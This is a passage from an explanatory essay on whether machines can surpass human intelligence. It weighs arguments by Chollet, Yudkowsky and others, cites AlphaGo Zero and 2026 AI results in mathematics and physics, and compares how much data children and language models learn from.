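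A more general rule can predict almost as well as a specialized one. Suppose a forecaster who gave an outcome a probability of *p* loses log₂(1/*p*) bits when that outcome occurs. Over 200 tosses of the 73 percent coin, the fixed rule would lose about 168 bits on average, and Laplace's rule would lose only about 3 more.

So one mind can be more general than another if it can solve a wider range of the problems our world contains. People are more general than octopuses, and a machine could be more general than people. In later writing from 2019, quoted by Yampolskiy, Chollet similarly describes general intelligence as a spectrum and sees no reason in advance to treat human cognitive efficiency as an upper bound.

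Chollet's 2017 essay also argued that if a better brain were enough to solve problems that defeat everyone else, people with exceptionally high IQs would already be solving them. Yudkowsky answers that people's brains are too similar for this to be strong evidence. If an ability required ten genetic variants, each carried by half the population, only about one person in 1,000 would have all ten. Natural selection could hardly build up such a rare ability, so any complex mental machinery must be common to nearly everyone. The best human performance is therefore a poor guide to what a different design could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee's abilities would have been a poor guide to whether humans could reach the Moon.

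Yudkowsky's main example of a different design is AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program that DeepMind announced in 2017. It learned the game in three days by playing against itself, without studying human games, and then beat an earlier program that had defeated one of the world's best players. A single machine had thus exceeded what people had achieved together in more than 2,000 years of accumulating knowledge of Go. Kelly asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence, and AlphaGo Zero shows that they were not at the limit in Go.

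Yudkowsky challenges anyone who thinks Go is a special case to explain why. Kelly's essay contains a partial answer. A program can play millions of games in a few days because the rules are complete and the winner is always clear. A biologist has to wait for cells to grow, and even physicists 1,000 times as intelligent as today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Mathematics is more like Go, because a computer can check a proof in seconds or hours. We should therefore expect machines to overtake people sooner in mathematics than in biology.

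### Tasks that people cannot do

Yampolskiy argues that people overestimate how general their intelligence is because they judge intelligence by tasks that people can do. We call walking easy because nearly everyone can do it, and playing the violin hard because it takes talent and effort, but we hardly notice the tasks that are impossible for all of us. Intelligence tests leave such tasks out, since a question that everyone fails can't be used to measure differences between people. Computers can already do some of them, such as estimating a person's age from a retinal photograph or working out a password from the sound of someone typing it.

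Yampolskiy also quotes a thought experiment by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, in which someone cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random order. The nerve would carry as much information as before, but LeCun is certain that the child would never see as well as other people. The visual cortex relies on neighbouring fibres carrying signals from neighbouring parts of the scene. A simple artificial network that connects every input to every unit in the next layer would do equally well with either order, because it starts with no assumption about which inputs are neighbours. However, it needs more examples than a network that starts with the right assumption.

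A small change to a task can also take it beyond human skill. People are good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map. But when they look for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point, according to a 1996 study that Chollet cites.

These examples show that it is easy to find a task at which a machine outperforms every human. They also suggest that tests built from human tasks understate what machines can do. But most people who ask whether machines can exceed us care about tasks that people value and have tried hard to do well.

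### Mathematics and physics

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that each carry a $1 million prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow that follows these equations could ever reach infinite speed, which they call a blowup. OpenAI's system proved that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

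Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 AI agents, language models that can use software tools and message each other, worked on the problem for 88 hours. After about 50 hours they found blowups in the Euler equations, a simpler version without viscosity, and then turned to the full problem. They produced about 130 billion tokens (words and pieces of words), which would take about 1,500 years to type at 120 words per minute. A program called Lean checked every step of the proof. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was working on the same approach with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. He says OpenAI adopted it after hearing of their progress, but OpenAI denies having seen their work.

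Nobody had published a solution before, so the system exceeded what all people together had done. But it started from the ideas of two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed the method of applying a smooth force. In The Straits Times' *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Antieau says the AI built on the work of people who had studied such problems for many years. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so the result is still an achievement. The human competitors also had help from AI, since Buckmaster used OpenAI's coding assistant throughout.

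Announced successes don't show how often such systems fail. In August, OpenAI announced results on ten other open problems and estimated that the tokens needed to find them would cost about $2,000 in total. Zvi reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had also tried other major problems without success.

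Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) designed a fairer test in *FrontierMath Erdős*. They chose 68 unsolved problems from a collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3 percent), and the others solved none. The score is low, but people had solved none of the 68, and the budget was small. OpenAI said that an effort like the one on the Navier–Stokes problem would have cost a customer $15 million, which is 50,000 times as much.

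FrontierMath Tier 4 tests AI systems on research-level problems that people have already solved, which professional mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI. The best model solved about 5 percent of them in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6 percent in September 2026. QbitAI's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that AI systems had by then solved every problem at least once, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

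A typical person would probably solve none of these problems, but how the best people would do is harder to estimate. In 2025 Epoch AI gave eight teams of mathematicians and strong students four and a half hours to work on 23 other FrontierMath problems. The average team solved about 19 percent, and about 35 percent of the problems were solved by at least one team. If all mathematicians worked together with unlimited time, they would presumably score close to 100 percent, because the people who wrote the problems know the answers.

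The yardsticks are easier to tell apart in physics. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from experts in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. A leading expert on the relevant topic could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, but the team doubts that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. GPT-6 Astra solved 49, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The problem it failed gives a curve and asks for an equation that would produce it. The team at first marked several of its other answers wrong, but then found errors in the experts' solutions.

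On this set of problems, the model therefore did better than any one person could, and about as well as all the experts together. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already have surpassed the best human researchers at concrete calculations. They caution that each model attempted the full set only once under each condition, and that the answers might have leaked because some experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems.

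Most of the problems involve applying known techniques to new cases. In the team's experience, AI agents are worse at choosing an interesting problem, or at switching to a simpler one when the original proves too hard. *PHYRD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems that change the assumptions behind a published result. Without tools, five models solved between 19 and 74 percent of 43 such problems. Most did better with tools, but they still made conceptual errors and left out parts of arguments.

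The roboticist Hans Moravec expected machines to overtake people at some tasks well before others. In a passage from 1998 that Yampolskiy quotes, Moravec imagines human abilities as a landscape that a flood of computing power slowly covers. Arithmetic is in the lowlands, chess and proving theorems are in the foothills, and movement and social interaction are on the highest peaks. Natural selection has been improving animals' movements for hundreds of millions of years but has done little specifically for formal mathematics, so it makes sense that machines would overtake people in mathematics first.

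### How much children and models need to learn

A language model learns from far more words than a child hears. Children hear an estimated 2 to 7 million words a year, or fewer than 100 million by the age of 13, according to the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text. The table compares 100 million words with the amounts of text that OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba reported using to train three models, counting each token as three-quarters of a word.

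| Learner | Words | Compared with the child |
|---|---|---|
| Child, by age 13 | 100 million | 1 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 225 billion | 2,250 times |
| Llama 3 (2024) | 11 trillion | 110,000 times |
| Qwen3 (2025) | 27 trillion | 270,000 times |

Developers of the leading models of 2026 mostly keep these figures secret. The comparison is also a little unfair, because the models learn dozens of languages and a great deal of law, medicine and programming. In the first BabyLM Challenge, in 2023, the best models trained on 100 million words did about as well on grammar tests as a model trained on trillions, so most of the extra text seems to teach models about the world rather than grammar.

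Children also learn from what they see. If each optic nerve carries 10 million bits per second, a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 144 terabytes through both eyes. At four bytes per token, the text used to train Qwen3 would take up about as much storage. But children who are blind from birth learn to speak and reason well, so most of that visual information can't be essential.

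Evolution may have given children a head start in learning language. The whole human genome holds at most 0.75 gigabytes, far too little to make up for the trillions of words that language models train on and children never hear, but it could contain a better method of learning. Since children can learn a language from so few words, engineers have good reason to think that more efficient training methods are possible.

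AlphaGo Zero also needed much more practice than a person. It played 4.9 million games in its three days of training, while someone who played ten games a day for 20 years would play 73,000.

After training, however, a model can sometimes learn a new task more efficiently than people do. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96 percent of the levels, and about half as many on average. According to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*, Astra was compared with the median number of actions among people who completed a level, so it beat a typical successful player but not necessarily the best one. Its score of 99.9 percent depended on software that preserved its reasoning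 between steps. With the standard software, it scored at most 62.7 percent.

Whether people or models learn more efficiently therefore depends on how much of their earlier learning we count. Children need far less language than models do to become competent speakers. But if we count only the actions each takes in an unfamiliar puzzle, GPT-6 Astra can be more efficient than a typical adult.

### Improvement without copying

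None of these systems is a copy of a brain, and the amount of text they need suggests that they work differently from us. Their success is therefore almost no evidence that engineers could copy a brain, and it would be just as impressive if copying a brain proved impossible.

AI systems are much better evidence that engineers can improve on human minds, one task at a time. Training is mostly a search by small steps, but designers choose what to train and can run thousands of copies of the trained system on fast hardware. The Navier–Stokes agents had both advantages.

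A system trained on human writing could do better than the people who wrote it by combining what many people know. If 101 people each have an independent 60 percent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. A system that learned to give the majority's answer would therefore do better than any of the individuals. Developers can also reward a system for results that a computer can check, such as a valid proof or a won game, and AlphaGo Zero learned entirely in this way.

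Today's language models still get most of their knowledge from people. GPT-6 Astra would not have learned any mathematics without human writing. A mathematician who grew up without teachers or books would not know much mathematics either, and we don't usually credit the teachers with the mathematician's theorems.

The results also don't show that machines can understand something that people cannot. Deutsch, who thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation, could attribute all of them to differences in speed and memory. OpenAI's agents were the first to solve the full Navier–Stokes problem, but mathematicians might well have solved it within a few years. Buckmaster and Alpöge had already found blowups in the forced Euler equations before OpenAI began its effort.
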